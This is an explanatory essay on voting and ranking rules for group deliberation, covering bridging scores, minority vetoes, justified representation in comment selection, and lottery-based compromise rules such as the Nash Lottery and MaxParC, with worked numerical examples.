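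If they are right, unequal influence can't be justified as compensation for weaker individual votes. What the small group stands to lose could still justify it, as could the difference in power between the groups as wholes. How strong these reasons are depends on the group. They are strong for a community that has lost every vote on its own language for decades, and weak for ten people whom a clustering algorithm happened to put together.

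A rule can also protect minorities without giving a group of ten as much blocking power as a group of ninety. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies which options a society should accept when it may accept any number of them. Its "disapproval veto core" gives groups blocking power in proportion to their size. A group can block an option if none of its members approves it and all of them prefer a large enough share of the options to it. For a group with 30 percent of the voters, that share must be more than 70 percent. With ten options, a united group of this size can therefore block only its two worst.

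This rule needs no preset groups, because any set of voters with the same objection can use it. It also respects anonymity. But voters have to rank the options as well as approve them, and if there are only ten options, ten voters out of a hundred can't block any of them. Dong and colleagues prefer a variant in which a minority's blocking power also depends on how much approval the disputed option has. This variant is a compromise between proportional protection and a majority threshold.

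### How thresholds favor the status quo

A threshold favors the status quo, whereas a ranking can treat it like any other option. Suppose a reform needs approval from at least half of each of two groups, one with 60 members and the other with 40. If 58 of the 60 and 19 of the 40 approve, the reform fails despite its 77 approvals. The status quo stays in place even if only the other 23 people approve of it.

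The bias here comes from the threshold, not the bridging score. If the status quo were scored as an option, its minimum would be 2/60, or about 0.03, and the reform's would be 0.475, so the reform would win under the minimum rule.

Under a bridging rule, the smaller a group is, the fewer of its members it takes to block a change. With groups of 90 and 10, six objectors in the small group can stop a reform that the other 94 people approve. Under a two-thirds supermajority rule, blocking it would take 34 objectors, whichever group they belonged to.

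How high a threshold should be depends on what each side stands to gain or lose. Suppose that each opponent of a change loses c times as much as each supporter gains. The change then has a positive total benefit only if its supporters' share of the vote exceeds

c / (1 + c).

If opponents lose twice as much as supporters gain, the right threshold is two thirds. Rae called such differences "positional preferences", and Schmitz and Tröger note that these preferences can make any supermajority threshold the best one. For six objectors to outweigh 94 supporters, each would have to lose almost 16 times as much as a supporter gains. That may be true of a plan to demolish the objectors' six houses, but it is a strong assumption to make about every proposal.

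In the example of the permanent minority, the effect of a bridging threshold depends on the default. If black voters unanimously oppose white supremacy and white voters unanimously support it, keeping it and ending it both have a minimum support of zero across the two groups, so neither can pass. A default of equal rights would protect the black voters completely, but under a default of white supremacy they could not end it without the consent of the people who benefit. They could win under majority rule by persuading about 500,000 white voters, but would need to persuade twice as many under a bridging threshold that requires half of each group.

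*When Should the Majority Rule?* (2025) makes a related distinction between limits on majorities that protect democracy and limits that subvert it. *Guarding Against Minority Rule* (2026), the same authors' reply to a critic, accepts limits that protect rights and the democratic process. It objects to institutions that let partisan minorities regularly defeat electoral majorities, such as legislatures that greatly overrepresent small regions. By that standard, a bridging threshold is easier to defend for decisions that could take away a group's rights than for ordinary budgets and laws.

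With a plain approval threshold, no one has to decide which groups deserve a veto. Dong and colleagues prove that such thresholds are the only rules that satisfy four conditions: anonymity, equal treatment of options that every voter values equally, no penalty for gaining an approval, and judging each option independently of the others. A bridging threshold must therefore break at least one of them. If the groups are preset, it breaks anonymity. If the groups come from votes on other options, as they do on Polis, it can break independence, because whether one option passes can depend on votes on the others.

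### Consensus or compromise

The rules disagree partly because there are two ideas of what a group decision is for. Nehring and Pivato (2018), in *The median rule in judgement aggregation*, distinguish consensus from compromise. A consensus, in their sense, is the view an impartial observer would find most plausible given what the members think. A compromise is the view that best accommodates the members, as judged from each member's own perspective. A court or a fact-checking system mainly needs a consensus, while a town dividing its budget mainly needs a compromise.

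Bridging makes most sense for consensus when people in the same camp make the same mistakes. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and camps of 90 and 10 people each vote as a bloc. Each bloc is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the other. Majority rule follows the larger camp, so it is also right 70 percent of the time. Both camps are right in 49 percent of cases and both are wrong in 9 percent, so when they agree, they are right in 49 out of 58 cases, or about 84 percent.

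In the other 42 percent of cases the camps disagree, and a rule that requires both to agree gives no answer. This loses little, because the larger camp is right in only half of those cases. But the calculation depends on the camps being about equally reliable. If the smaller camp were right only half the time, its agreement would add no information, and requiring it would leave more questions unanswered. Two camps can also share a misconception, which makes their agreement less informative than it looks.

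Nehring and Pivato suggest measuring a person's "burden of compromise" by counting the issues on which the collective view differs from that person's own. Their median rule chooses the view with the smallest total burden. When a group must choose one option from approval ballots, the median rule selects the option with the most approvals, as approval voting does.

A supporter of bridging might care more about how the burden is divided between groups. A person's burden is 0 if they approve the winner and not the loser, 2 if they approve the loser and not the winner, and 1 if they approve both or neither. The table shows how this burden is divided under the two choices from the electorate of 90 and 10.

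| Choice | Winner | Average burden in the group of 90 | Average burden in the group of 10 | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| A or B | B | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| A or C | A | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| A or C | C | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

C is a real compromise by this measure. It raises the average burden slightly, from 0.9 to 1.1, but lowers the burden on the worse-off group from 1.8 to 1.2. B is worse than A even if only the worse-off group's burden counts, because choosing B raises the highest group burden from 1.1 to 1.9. The minimum rule still picks B because it takes into account that a tenth of each group approves B, but not that 81 people lose the only option they approved.

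## Does bridging leave minorities unrepresented?

Bridging can leave minorities unrepresented, particularly when a platform picks several comments at once. If only one option can win, some group often has to go without. Ten places usually leave room for something from everyone, but a bridging rule scores each comment separately, without considering who already has a comment they like. All of the top ten may therefore be chosen because the same few moderates supported them.

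*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a platform must choose three of five comments for twelve people, split into two camps of six. One comment is popular only in the first camp and another only in the second. The other three all have the same two approvers, one from each camp. The minimum rule scores these three 1/6 each and the two popular comments 0, so it picks those three, leaving ten people with no comment they approve.

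*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes the same problem with 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats, where only one moderate in each party agrees with anyone in the other. A threshold would exclude comments that only 1 percent of each party likes. But if moderates were 30 percent of each party, their comments could pass a lenient threshold and fill the list, leaving the other 70 percent unrepresented.

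### Justified representation

Justified representation is a guarantee about the whole selection. When n voters choose k items, any group of at least n/k voters who all approve some item in common must include at least one person who approves a chosen item. The threshold is n/k because the guarantee is based on proportionality. If 100 voters choose ten items, ten people are a tenth of the voters and can claim a tenth of the selection. If only one item is chosen, the guarantee covers only a group that contains every voter, so it has almost no effect.

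Revel and colleagues illustrate the need for it with 100 voters and ten places. Sixty voters approve the same ten comments, and the other forty approve ten different ones. If we add ten cross-camp comments that the same six of the sixty and the same four of the forty also approve, the minimum rule scores each of these at 0.10 and all the others at 0.

| Rule | Comments from the 60's list | Comments from the 40's list | Cross-camp comments | Voters who approve none of the ten |
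|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most approvals | 10 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Minimum rule | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Minimum rule with justified representation | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Minimum rule with balanced justified representation | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Counting approvals leaves the smaller camp unrepresented, and the minimum rule leaves nearly everyone unrepresented. Justified representation avoids both outcomes by requiring at least one comment for each camp. This requirement is weak, though, because one comment for the camp of 60 and nine for the camp of 40 would also satisfy it.

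Balanced justified representation, which the computer scientist Sara Fish and her co-authors introduced, is stricter. It requires a way to divide the voters equally among the chosen comments so that every group of at least n/k voters with an approved comment in common includes someone who approves the comment they were assigned. Without the cross-camp comments, only a split of six and four passes. If the forty had three comments, these would have room for only thirty of them. The other ten would all be assigned comments they don't approve, and they are a large enough group to violate the requirement. With the cross-camp comments, a few voters in each camp can go without a comment they approve, but there is still room for at most two cross-camp comments.

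Changing the score can also produce proportional results. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* describes a method in which each voter adds 1 to the score for the first chosen comment they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. The sixth comment for the sixty adds 60/6, or 10, and the fourth for the forty adds 40/4, also 10. A seventh for the sixty would add only about 8.6 and a fifth for the forty only 8, so the best selection is again six and four. Adding comments one at a time also ranks them, with first place going to the sixty, second to the forty and third to the sixty, so someone who reads only the top of the list sees both camps.

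None of these methods requires data on anyone's party or religion. Revel and colleagues consider this a practical advantage because privacy law often keeps platforms from inferring these traits, and the groups that matter in a discussion of a city budget differ from those that matter in a discussion of basketball.

### What the guarantee costs

Revel and colleagues define the price of the guarantee as a ratio. They take the highest total score that any k comments can reach and divide it by the highest total that k comments can reach while satisfying justified representation. In the table, the minimum rule's total falls from 1.0 to 0.8, so the price is 1.25. (The balanced version lowers the total to 0.2, a price of 5.)

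Under the minimum rule, the guarantee can reduce the best possible total score by a factor of up to k, but no more. No selection of k comments can total more than k times the score of the best comment. If somebody approves that comment, some selection that satisfies the guarantee includes it. If fewer than k comments are enough to satisfy the guarantee, there is a free place for it. If all k are needed, each must serve a separate group of n/k voters. Someone who approves the best comment belongs to one of those groups, so it can replace that group's comment and the group still has a member who approves a selected comment. The resulting selection totals at least the best comment's score, so the reduction is at most a factor of k.

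A case that reaches this limit has 100 voters in ten blocs of ten. One bloc has five members from each of two camps, and all ten approve the same ten comments. Each of the other nine blocs lies within a single camp and approves one comment of its own. The minimum rule gives all ten places to the mixed bloc's comments, because only they have support in both camps. The guarantee requires a place for each of the other nine blocs' comments, which leaves only one for a bridging comment.

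The price is much lower if opinions fall into a few groups. Suppose that the voters divide into g groups, with g smaller than k, and that each group has a comment all its members approve. Choosing those g comments gives everyone something they approve, which satisfies the guarantee. The remaining k − g places can go to the comments with the highest scores. Since these are the best of the original k, they keep at least a share (k − g)/k of the total, so the price is at most

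k / (k − g).

With ten places and two groups, that is 1.25, exactly the price in the table. The argument works for any scoring rule.

A group can claim a place only if all its members agree on at least one comment, which is rare. Revel and colleagues therefore also simulated two opposed groups whose members' rankings vary around a typical ranking for the group. The price stayed close to 1 when rankings varied little within each group. It rose as they varied more, then fell again once people disagreed so much that few groups were united enough to claim a place.

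### Tests on comments about campus protests

Revel and colleagues tested the guarantee on two Remesh sessions from the summer of 2024, each with about 300 Americans. Participants answered ten questions about campus protests and the right to assemble. For each question, the researchers compared three ways of selecting eight comments. The first ranked comments by engagement, measured here by the number of approvals. The second applied the minimum rule to left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants. The third used Google's Perspective software, which rates a comment's wording for qualities such as curiosity, respect and reasoning.

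To satisfy the guarantee, the researchers used an algorithm called GreedyCC. It repeatedly adds the comment that the most still unrepresented participants approve, as long as at least n/k of them approve it. It then fills the remaining places by score. Participants count as unrepresented if they approve none of the eight comments.

| Ranking | Unrepresented before | Unrepresented after | Average price | Questions where the original selection met the guarantee |
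|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement ranking | 18% | 5% | 1.05 | 3 of 10 |
| Minimum rule | 15% | 4% | 1.06 | 5 of 10 |
| Perspective | 5% | 2% | 1.12 | 10 of 10 |

(The Perspective figures are averages of the results for each question. The paper's text gives 4 percent and a price of 1.18.)

Bridging represented slightly more people than engagement ranking on average, but it did worse on three of the ten questions. On one of these, about what makes a protest appropriate, 28 percent of participants approved none of the comments selected by bridging, compared with 25 percent for engagement ranking.

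The price was low because GreedyCC never needed more than two of the eight places. Even 1.06 overstates the loss the guarantee requires. On half the questions, the minimum rule's selection already met the guarantee, so the true price was 1, and any loss came from GreedyCC representing more people than the guarantee required. This also explains part of the benefit. On the question of how administrators had handled the protests, the original bridging selection left 23 percent of participants unrepresented but still met the guarantee, because too few of them agreed on any one comment. GreedyCC reduced the unrepresented share to 2 percent.

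These percentages depend on votes that Remesh mostly predicted. According to Revel and Pénigaud, the reported accuracy of its predictions is 75 to 80 percent. If one prediction in five were wrong at random, only about a sixth of the people who approve none of eight comments would appear in the data as approving none, so more people could be unrepresented than the percentages suggest. Prediction may also have improved Perspective's results, since the model may predict more approval for long comments, which Perspective tends to rate highly. A platform would have other reasons to be cautious about ranking by tone. Revel and colleagues cite research in which civility classifiers disproportionately flagged comments in African-American English and comments about encounters with racism.

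*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares more rules on six questions from the same Remesh data. It classes two questions as controversial, because five randomly chosen comments left more than 20 percent of participants unrepresented, and four as consensual, because five such comments left fewer than 5 percent unrepresented. The rules include approval counts, the minimum rule across political groups, random choice, a diversity rule that picks comments with very different patterns of votes, and algorithms based on ordinary and balanced justified representation. The paper also tests a new algorithm, DiverseBJR, which adds a preference for dissimilar comments to the balanced version.

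On the controversial questions, bridging consistently represented more people than approval counts, which did no better than random choice and sometimes did worse. Bridging also covered more of the range of opinion. It generally represented fewer people than the three algorithms based on justified representation, and the gap was largest with only a few places. DiverseBJR usually did best with two or three places. With more places, the simple diversity rule sometimes beat the ordinary and balanced versions of justified representation.

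Bridging was still the best way to find a comment that every political group accepts. On that measure, the representation algorithms did about as well as approval counts. A facilitator therefore has good reason to use bridging to choose one sentence for a joint statement, but more reason to use a representation rule when choosing five comments to start a discussion.

Two controversial questions, both about protests, are not much evidence. Hafid and colleagues repeated the comparison on complete votes from a British study, but they left out the minimum rule because the public data did not include participants' politics. The results for bridging still rest on predicted votes. The formal definition of balance in their paper is also too strict to use. It requires someone in each group to be matched with the specific comment the group shares, which no selection could achieve in the example of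 the sixty and the forty. Their algorithm matches people with any comment they approve, as in the version described above.

### Does looking for agreement hide conflict?

Suppose landlords and tenants agree that a city should publish average rents but disagree about whether it should cap them. A bridging rule ranks publication at the top of the list and rent caps near the bottom, even though the dispute is about caps. Someone who reads only the top of the list could conclude that the two sides mostly agree, which benefits whichever side prefers the current law.

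Political theorists known as agonists object to this kind of result on principle. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) summarizes the view of Chantal Mouffe, the best known of them, that conflicts between interests, values and ways of living are at the core of democracy, and that people should embrace them respectfully instead of trying to reduce them. Mouffe distinguishes antagonism, in which people treat opponents as enemies, from agonism, in which they treat them as adversaries with a right to take part. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) notes that agonistic debate can be passionate and deeply contentious, as long as each side respects that right. A ranking that demotes every comment one side dislikes does not make this distinction, so it demotes fair arguments as well as insults.

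Hafid and colleagues warn that seeking consensus can hide conflicts between people's preferences and exclude minority views. Revel and Pénigaud argue that there is no single collective will for an algorithm to discover, and they want summaries to report both common ground and disagreements that cannot be resolved. They also cite the agonist argument that no way of dividing society into camps is neutral, which would apply to any choice of groups to bridge.

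*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an argument by Volpe that Jürgen Habermas, whom people often associate with consensus, never said deliberation should be structured to end in it. Volpe was criticizing the Habermas Machine, a system of language models that drafts statements for a group to endorse. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues, about AI assistants more generally, that real conflicts of value should stay visible in deliberation.

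Ovadya and Thorburn partly address this concern by describing the purpose of bridging as creating space for "productive conflict" as well as cooperation, so they don't want disagreement to disappear. But the usual bridging scores measure approval, so a sharp statement of one side's case gets a low score however productive it might be.

The deliberative theorists Simon Niemeyer and John Dryzek offer a better answer with their concept of meta-consensus, which means agreement about the terms of a dispute. People can accept the same values as legitimate, the same beliefs as credible and the same options as worth considering, and still disagree about what to do. Both sides could approve a comment that tenants' security and landlords' costs both matter, and a reader could learn from it what the conflict is about. Making such a comment vaguer might make its supporters less enthusiastic, as highly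 ambiguous statements did in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*.

The objection is therefore strongest when a platform shows only bridging comments. Polis also lists the comments that set each group apart, which makes the main conflict much easier to see. Justified representation helps too, because it can put comments for and against rent caps on the same list, but it doesn't guarantee representation for a group smaller than n/k.

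### A veto when only one option can win

When a city decides whether to cap rents, only one side can win. One way to protect minorities in such decisions is to give each group a veto in proportion to its size, like the one Dong and colleagues study. The economist Hervé Moulin introduced this principle for ranked ballots in 1981. *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) formulates it as the requirement that a given share of the voters should be able to veto the same share of the candidates. Moulin proved that at least one candidate always survives, and often many do. *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) reports that about half survive on average when there are many voters, few candidates and random preferences.

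The proportional veto principle is hard to apply to approval ballots because turning them into rankings means inventing an order among the options each voter rejects. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) gives an example with three voters and four options, a, b, c and d. One voter approves b and c, another b and d, and the third c and d. If the invented orders all happen to place a third and the other rejected option last, the three voters veto b, c and d, leaving only a, which nobody approves.

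Halpern and colleagues instead use a voter's flexibility, the share of options that the voter approves. Suppose every member of a group approves at least a share s of the options. They show that the best possible rule can guarantee that at least one member approves the winner if the group contains more than a share 1 − s of all voters. Approval voting guarantees this only if the group contains more than a share 1/(1 + s). For example, if every member approves half the options, the group needs more than half of all voters under the best rule and more than two thirds under approval voting.

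The best rule gives each approval a weight of 1/(1 − f), where f is the voter's flexibility, and picks the option with the highest total. The proof uses an equivalent rule, in which each voter gives 1/(1 − f) penalty points to every option they reject and the option with the fewest points wins. With m options, a voter rejects (1 − f) × m of them and so gives out m points. The n voters together give out at most n × m points, an average of at most n per option, so the winner has at most n. In a group whose members all have flexibility of at least s, each member who rejects the winner gives it at least 1/(1 − s) points, so at most (1 − s) × n members can reject it.

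Suppose 100 voters are choosing among ten options. Forty approve only option X. The other sixty reject X and each approve five of the remaining nine options. Their approvals are spread evenly, so each of the nine gets 33 or 34. Approval voting picks X with 40 approvals, although the other sixty voters all reject it. Under the weighted rule, each approval from the forty counts as about 1.1 and each from the sixty as 2. X then scores about 44, and one of the other options wins with 68.

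This rule does little for small minorities. A group with 10 percent of the voters gets the guarantee only if its members approve more than 90 percent of the options. The rule mainly protects large groups whose members accept many outcomes but can't agree on a favorite.

It can also conflict with justified representation when there are several places to fill. Suppose 18 voters fill two places from ten options. Nine voters approve only option B. The other nine are more flexible. Each approves eight of the remaining nine options, and no two reject the same one of those nine. Justified representation requires B, because its nine supporters are half the voters. Whichever option takes the other place, one flexible voter rejects it and so approves neither winner, despite approving eight of the ten options. Choosing two options other than B would give every flexible voter an option they approve,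 but would give B's supporters none.

Whether flexible voters deserve extra weight depends on why they approve so many options. Halpern and colleagues describe an election in which one party runs twenty candidates and another runs two. The larger party's voters approve more candidates without being any more willing to compromise. Similarly, one camp on a platform like Polis could make its members look flexible by posting many versions of the same comment. Extra weight makes more sense when a community chooses among a fixed list of projects, since someone who accepts most of them probably has a serious objection to the few they reject.

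## Can a voting rule make compromise pay for strategic voters?

In theory, a voting rule can give strategic voters a reason to compromise if the majority isn't certain to win. Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and Forest Simmons of Portland Community College study rules that let each voter control an equal share of the winning probability. If two camps can't agree, chance decides between their favorites, so a camp with 55 percent of the voters has a 45 percent risk of losing. Both camps may therefore do better by agreeing on a compromise.

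### Why a majority can ignore a compromise

Suppose 55 of 100 voters favor option A and 45 favor option B. Everyone values their own favorite at 100, the other camp's favorite at 0, and a compromise C at 80. C has an average value of 80, compared with 55 for A and 45 for B. Under approval voting, C wins with 100 approvals if everyone approves both C and their favorite. But A's 55 supporters can do better by approving only A, which then wins with 55 approvals to 45 each for B and C.

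*Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2024) calls a rule majoritarian if any group of more than half the voters can guarantee victory for an option of its choice. Approval voting, plurality voting (each voter names one option and the one with the most votes wins), instant-runoff voting (the option with the fewest first choices is repeatedly eliminated) and range voting (the utilitarian rule applied to ratings) are all majoritarian, so they let a united majority ignore C.

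Discussion doesn't remove the problem if the group falls back on a majority vote when talks fail. Heitzig and Simmons (2010), in *Some chance for consensus*, describe a ten-member body in which six favor the status quo, four favor a motion, and all ten like an amended motion almost as much as their favorite. The six have no reason to accept the amendment, because they get their favorite by refusing. The same is true if the status quo stays in place when talks fail.

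A bridging rule helps only partly. If its groups are the 55 voters and the 45 voters, the minimum rule gives A a score of zero. But once the 55 stop approving C, C also scores zero, and the result depends on how the organizers break ties. If they break them by total approvals, A wins. The smoothed product rule that Polis uses would also put A first, with a score of about 0.021, compared with about 0.017 each for B and C.

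### Random ballot as a fallback

Under random ballot, each voter names one option, and the option on a randomly drawn ballot wins. In the example, A has a 55 percent chance and B has 45 percent. Any group can give its chosen option a chance equal to the group's share of the voters. Nobody gains by naming an option other than their favorite, because a ballot affects the result only if it is drawn, and the option it names then wins.

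For the same reason, nobody would name C. The lottery is worth 55 to each supporter of A and 45 to each supporter of B, an average of 50.5, so random ballot by itself is even worse for the group than letting A win.

*Some chance for consensus* uses the lottery as a fallback instead. Each voter names a consensus option and a favorite. If everyone names the same consensus option, it wins. Otherwise, the favorite on a randomly drawn ballot wins. Both camps now prefer C to the lottery, because C is worth 80 to each of them, while the lottery is worth 55 to one camp and 45 to the other.

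The larger the majority, the better a compromise must be for the majority to accept it. If the two camps have 90 and 10 voters, the lottery is worth 90 to the larger camp, so that camp would reject a compromise worth 80. This method also requires unanimity, so one voter can block an option the other 99 want.

### The Nash Lottery

The Nash Lottery replaces the unanimity requirement with a calculation. Voters rate each option from 0 to 100, and the rule chooses the winning probabilities that maximize

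Σᵢ ln(Σₓ rᵢₓ × pₓ),

where rᵢₓ is voter i's rating of option x and pₓ is the probability that x wins. The inner sum is the voter's expected rating of the winner. Without the logarithm, the formula would be range voting, which gives the whole probability to the option with the highest total. The logarithm makes an extra point count for more when a voter expects little, and it rules out leaving anyone with an expected rating of zero if that can be avoided. Multiplying all of one voter's ratings by ten adds a constant to the sum and changes nothing, so the rule doesn't need a common unit of benefit.

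If the 55 rate only A above zero and the 45 rate only B above zero, the rule maximizes

55 × ln(p) + 45 × ln(1 − p),

where p is A's probability. The maximum is at p = 0.55, the same as under random ballot. Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, prove that only the logarithm gives every group power in proportion to its size.

When voters also rate C, it is certain to win if the camp of 55 voters rates it above 55 and the camp of 45 rates it above 45. Each threshold is the value of the fallback lottery to that camp. Honest ratings of 80 exceed both.

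Voters can still gain by being dishonest. If the 55 rate C at 40 while the 45 honestly rate it at 80, A gets a 25 percent chance and C gets 75 percent. This is worth 85 to the 55, compared with 80 for honesty. The 45 can protect themselves by rating C only slightly above 45. The same understatement by the 55 would then bring back the lottery between A and B, which is worse for them than C. Heitzig and Simmons prove that, for two camps of equal size, C can win for certain even if both vote strategically, and they conjecture the same for unequal camps.

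The Nash Lottery is hard to check by hand, and it can respond strangely to changes in ratings. In an example with two voters and three options, one voter raises the rating of their favorite from 50 to 100. The favorite's chance of winning rises from 25 to 50 percent, but the chance of that voter's least favorite rises from zero to 50 percent, and the compromise's chance falls from 75 percent to zero.

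### Maximal Partial Consensus

Heitzig and Simmons designed Maximal Partial Consensus, or MaxParC, to avoid these problems. Voters again rate options from 0 to 100, but each rating is a conditional promise. A rating of r means "I approve this option if fewer than r percent of voters don't approve it." A voter who rates an option 0 never approves it, and one who rates it 100 always does.

The conditions are meant to prevent free riding. Under a simpler rule, people approve options unconditionally, and the winner is the most widely approved option among those approved on a randomly drawn ballot. If everyone approves C, it is certain to win. But if 40 of the 45 supporters of B withdraw their approval of C, it still has 60 approvals, more than any other option. C then wins with 60 percent probability and B with 40 percent. This is worth 88 to the supporters of B and 48 to the supporters of A.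 The supporters of A would have been better off with the lottery, so they have a reason to withdraw their approval too.

MaxParC uses the same rule, but first derives approvals from voters' ratings. Suppose everyone rates their favorite at 100 and the other camp's favorite at 0. A's 55 supporters rate C at 45, and B's 45 supporters rate it at 55. To count approvals of C, MaxParC sorts the ballots from the lowest rating of C to the highest and finds the first ballot whose rating is higher than the percentage of ballots before it. That ballot and all later ones approve C. Here the first ballot qualifies, because it rates C at 45 and 0% of ballots come before it, so all 100 voters approve C. A has 55 approvals and B has 45. Whichever ballot is drawn, C is the most popular option it approves, so C wins for certain.

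The table shows what happens if some voters lower their rating of C to 0.

| Who withdraws | Approvals of C | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | C for certain |
| All of the 45 | 0 | A 55%, B 45% |
| All of the 55 | 0 | A 55%, B 45% |
| One of the 55 | 99 | C 99%, A 1% |

When the 45 withdraw, their ballots come first and fail. The next ballot has a rating of 45, and exactly 45 percent of the ballots come before it, so it fails too, as do all the others. So a camp that withdraws trades an outcome worth 80 for a lottery worth 55 or 45.

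A single defector, however, makes a small gain of 0.2 points, because one percentage point of probability moves from C to that voter's favorite. A larger group of defectors can gain much more. Lower ratings limit this gain, as the next table shows for cases where all other voters give C the same rating.

| Rating of C | Most defectors the agreement survives | Result if that many of the 45 defect | Value to each of the 45 | Value to each of the 55 |
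|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 44 | C 56%, B 44% | 88.8 | 44.8 |
| 31 | 30 | C 70%, B 30% | 86 | 56 |
| 11 | 10 | C 90%, B 10% | 82 | 72 |
| 1 | 0 | C for certain | 80 | 80 |

At a rating of 45, the 55 could end up worse off than under the lottery, which is worth 55 to them. At a rating of 1, nobody can gain by defecting. A single defector makes up 1 percent of the voters, so the share of defectors is no longer below 1 percent, everyone else's approval lapses, and the lottery returns. Heitzig and Simmons prove that these ratings form a strong equilibrium if everyone prefers C to the lottery. In a strong equilibrium, no group of voters, even one drawn from both camps, can change its ballots in a way that benefits all its members.

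But then one person can break the agreement, as under a unanimity rule, by misreading the ballot, supporting only their favorite out of habit, or sincerely hating C. Voters who expect some of this should give C a higher rating. One rule of thumb from Heitzig and Simmons has the larger camp rate C at 100 × (1 − 55/80), or about 31. The agreement then survives 30 defectors and leaves the 55 slightly better off than under the lottery, but it again lets a defector gain slightly. The agreement can't be both robust to mistakes and completely safe from free riders.

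Voters also have to coordinate. If everyone else supports only their own favorite, a single voter can't bring C back into contention by rating it higher, so the group can get stuck with the lottery. It may help to poll voters beforehand, or to let them see the current result and revise their ballots.

MaxParC can also reward a compromise that only some camps share. Suppose three camps have 35, 35 and 30 percent of the voters, and the first two share a compromise, Y, that the third dislikes. If the first two camps rate Y at 31, the third camp is too small to stop them from approving it. Y then wins with 70 percent probability, and the third camp's favorite with 30 percent. Under a majoritarian rule, the first two camps could make Y certain to win. The equilibrium is less secure when several separate groups of camps each have their own compromise, because camps from different groups may gain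 by supporting each other's favorites instead.

MaxParC has an advantage over the bridging rules because no one has to identify the camps. It treats all voters alike and gives the status quo no special protection. Adding an exact copy of an option doesn't change the other options' chances of winning, apart from ties, whereas it can change the winner under Blair and colleagues' scores. But MaxParC protects a minority by giving it a chance of winning, so a minority that can't find an acceptable compromise may still lose completely.

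### Simulated elections

Heitzig and Simmons compared ten rules in 2,587,812 simulated decisions, with 9 to 999 voters and 3 to 9 options. In some simulations, preferences were random. In others, voters formed blocs or preferred options close to their own position on a map of policies. Some simulated voters were honest, some supported only their favorite, and others used polls or coordinated with allies to vote strategically.

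Average satisfaction, on a scale where 0 percent means that a voter's least preferred option wins and 100 percent that their favorite does, was as follows:

| Rules | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Plurality, approval, range and instant-runoff voting | about 67% |
| MaxParC, the Nash Lottery and a simple Condorcet method | about 61% |
| Random ballot and two variants with a consensus option | about 57% |

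MaxParC therefore recovered less than half of what random ballot loses compared with the best majoritarian rules. It picked a winner with certainty in only about 19 percent of the simulations, although Heitzig and colleagues write that it leaves coin flips to "rare occasions". The Nash Lottery did so in about 11 percent. The most likely option won with an average probability of 69 percent under MaxParC and 56 percent under the Nash Lottery.

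The researchers included a purpose-built compromise option in half of the simulated decisions. That option appears to have won about 28 percent of the time under MaxParC, compared with 27 percent under approval voting and 43 percent under the Condorcet method. One reason the Condorcet method chose it more often is that a central option often beats every other option in pairwise votes when voters are spread across a map of policies. The simulations also covered many cases besides the one where MaxParC has its strongest advantage, which is two camps with a clear majority.

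Heitzig and colleagues emphasize that in more than three quarters of the decisions, the gap between the average voter and the worst-off voter under range voting was at least seven times the average benefit lost by switching to MaxParC. They interpret this as showing that the loss from choosing a fairer rule is small compared with the inequality that majoritarian rules produce. But MaxParC wouldn't necessarily close that gap. In two of the models that placed voters on a map, the majoritarian rules did better both for the worst-off voter and on average.

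The welfare figures are also expected values from before the draw. A 55/45 lottery between A and B is worth 55 to one camp and 45 to the other, which is nearly equal, but after the draw one camp has 100 and the other has 0. Expected values are a reasonable measure for a long series of similar decisions, but they understate the inequality of a single one.

Most simulated voters preferred the majoritarian results. On average, 59.4 percent of them did better under range voting than under MaxParC, while 34.4 percent did better under MaxParC. When MaxParC was compared with random ballot, 63.6 percent preferred MaxParC and 26.9 percent preferred random ballot. If the simulated voters had chosen a rule by majority vote, instant-runoff voting would have beaten each of the other nine rules. A majority may therefore be unwilling to adopt a rule that reduces its power, although real voters might also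 value fairness, which the simulated ones did not.

### A trial with people

Heitzig and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 616 paid participants recruited online. In each round, groups of five chose one of five ways to distribute money among themselves. One option favored a majority of three, two favored members of the minority, and two were compromises. Participants played eight rounds with plurality voting and eight with MaxParC, then said which rule they wanted for two more rounds.

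About 32 percent chose MaxParC. The researchers had calculated that 44.8 percent would do so if everyone understood the game and cared only about their own earnings. People who were more often in the majority were more likely to choose plurality voting, as were people who found MaxParC difficult. More risk-averse participants were less likely to choose plurality voting, so dislike of chance doesn't seem to explain the shortfall. These participants were also more likely to give the full compromise a high rating, which makes sense if they wanted to avoid the lottery.

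More than 68 percent of participants agreed that MaxParC was fair, so many of those who chose plurality voting must have thought so too. Participants earned an average of 35.5 points per round under MaxParC and 36.3 under plurality voting. The researchers expected MaxParC to select the best option for the group more often, so the lack of a gain suggests that participants often failed to coordinate on that option.

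The trial probably understates how hard the rule is to use. The analysis excluded 420 of the 1,096 people who started because they failed an attention check. Computer players, which always played the equilibrium strategy, filled empty places in about half the rounds. On the other hand, participants had only 45 seconds per decision and could not talk to each other, whereas a real group could discuss a compromise before voting.

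### When is it reasonable to let chance decide?

These rules use chance to give the majority a reason to negotiate. If the negotiation succeeds, the compromise wins for certain. When no compromise exists, the lottery still gives the minority a chance of winning, which it would not have under majority rule. Societies already accept lotteries for some purposes, such as assigning school places or selecting members of citizens' assemblies.

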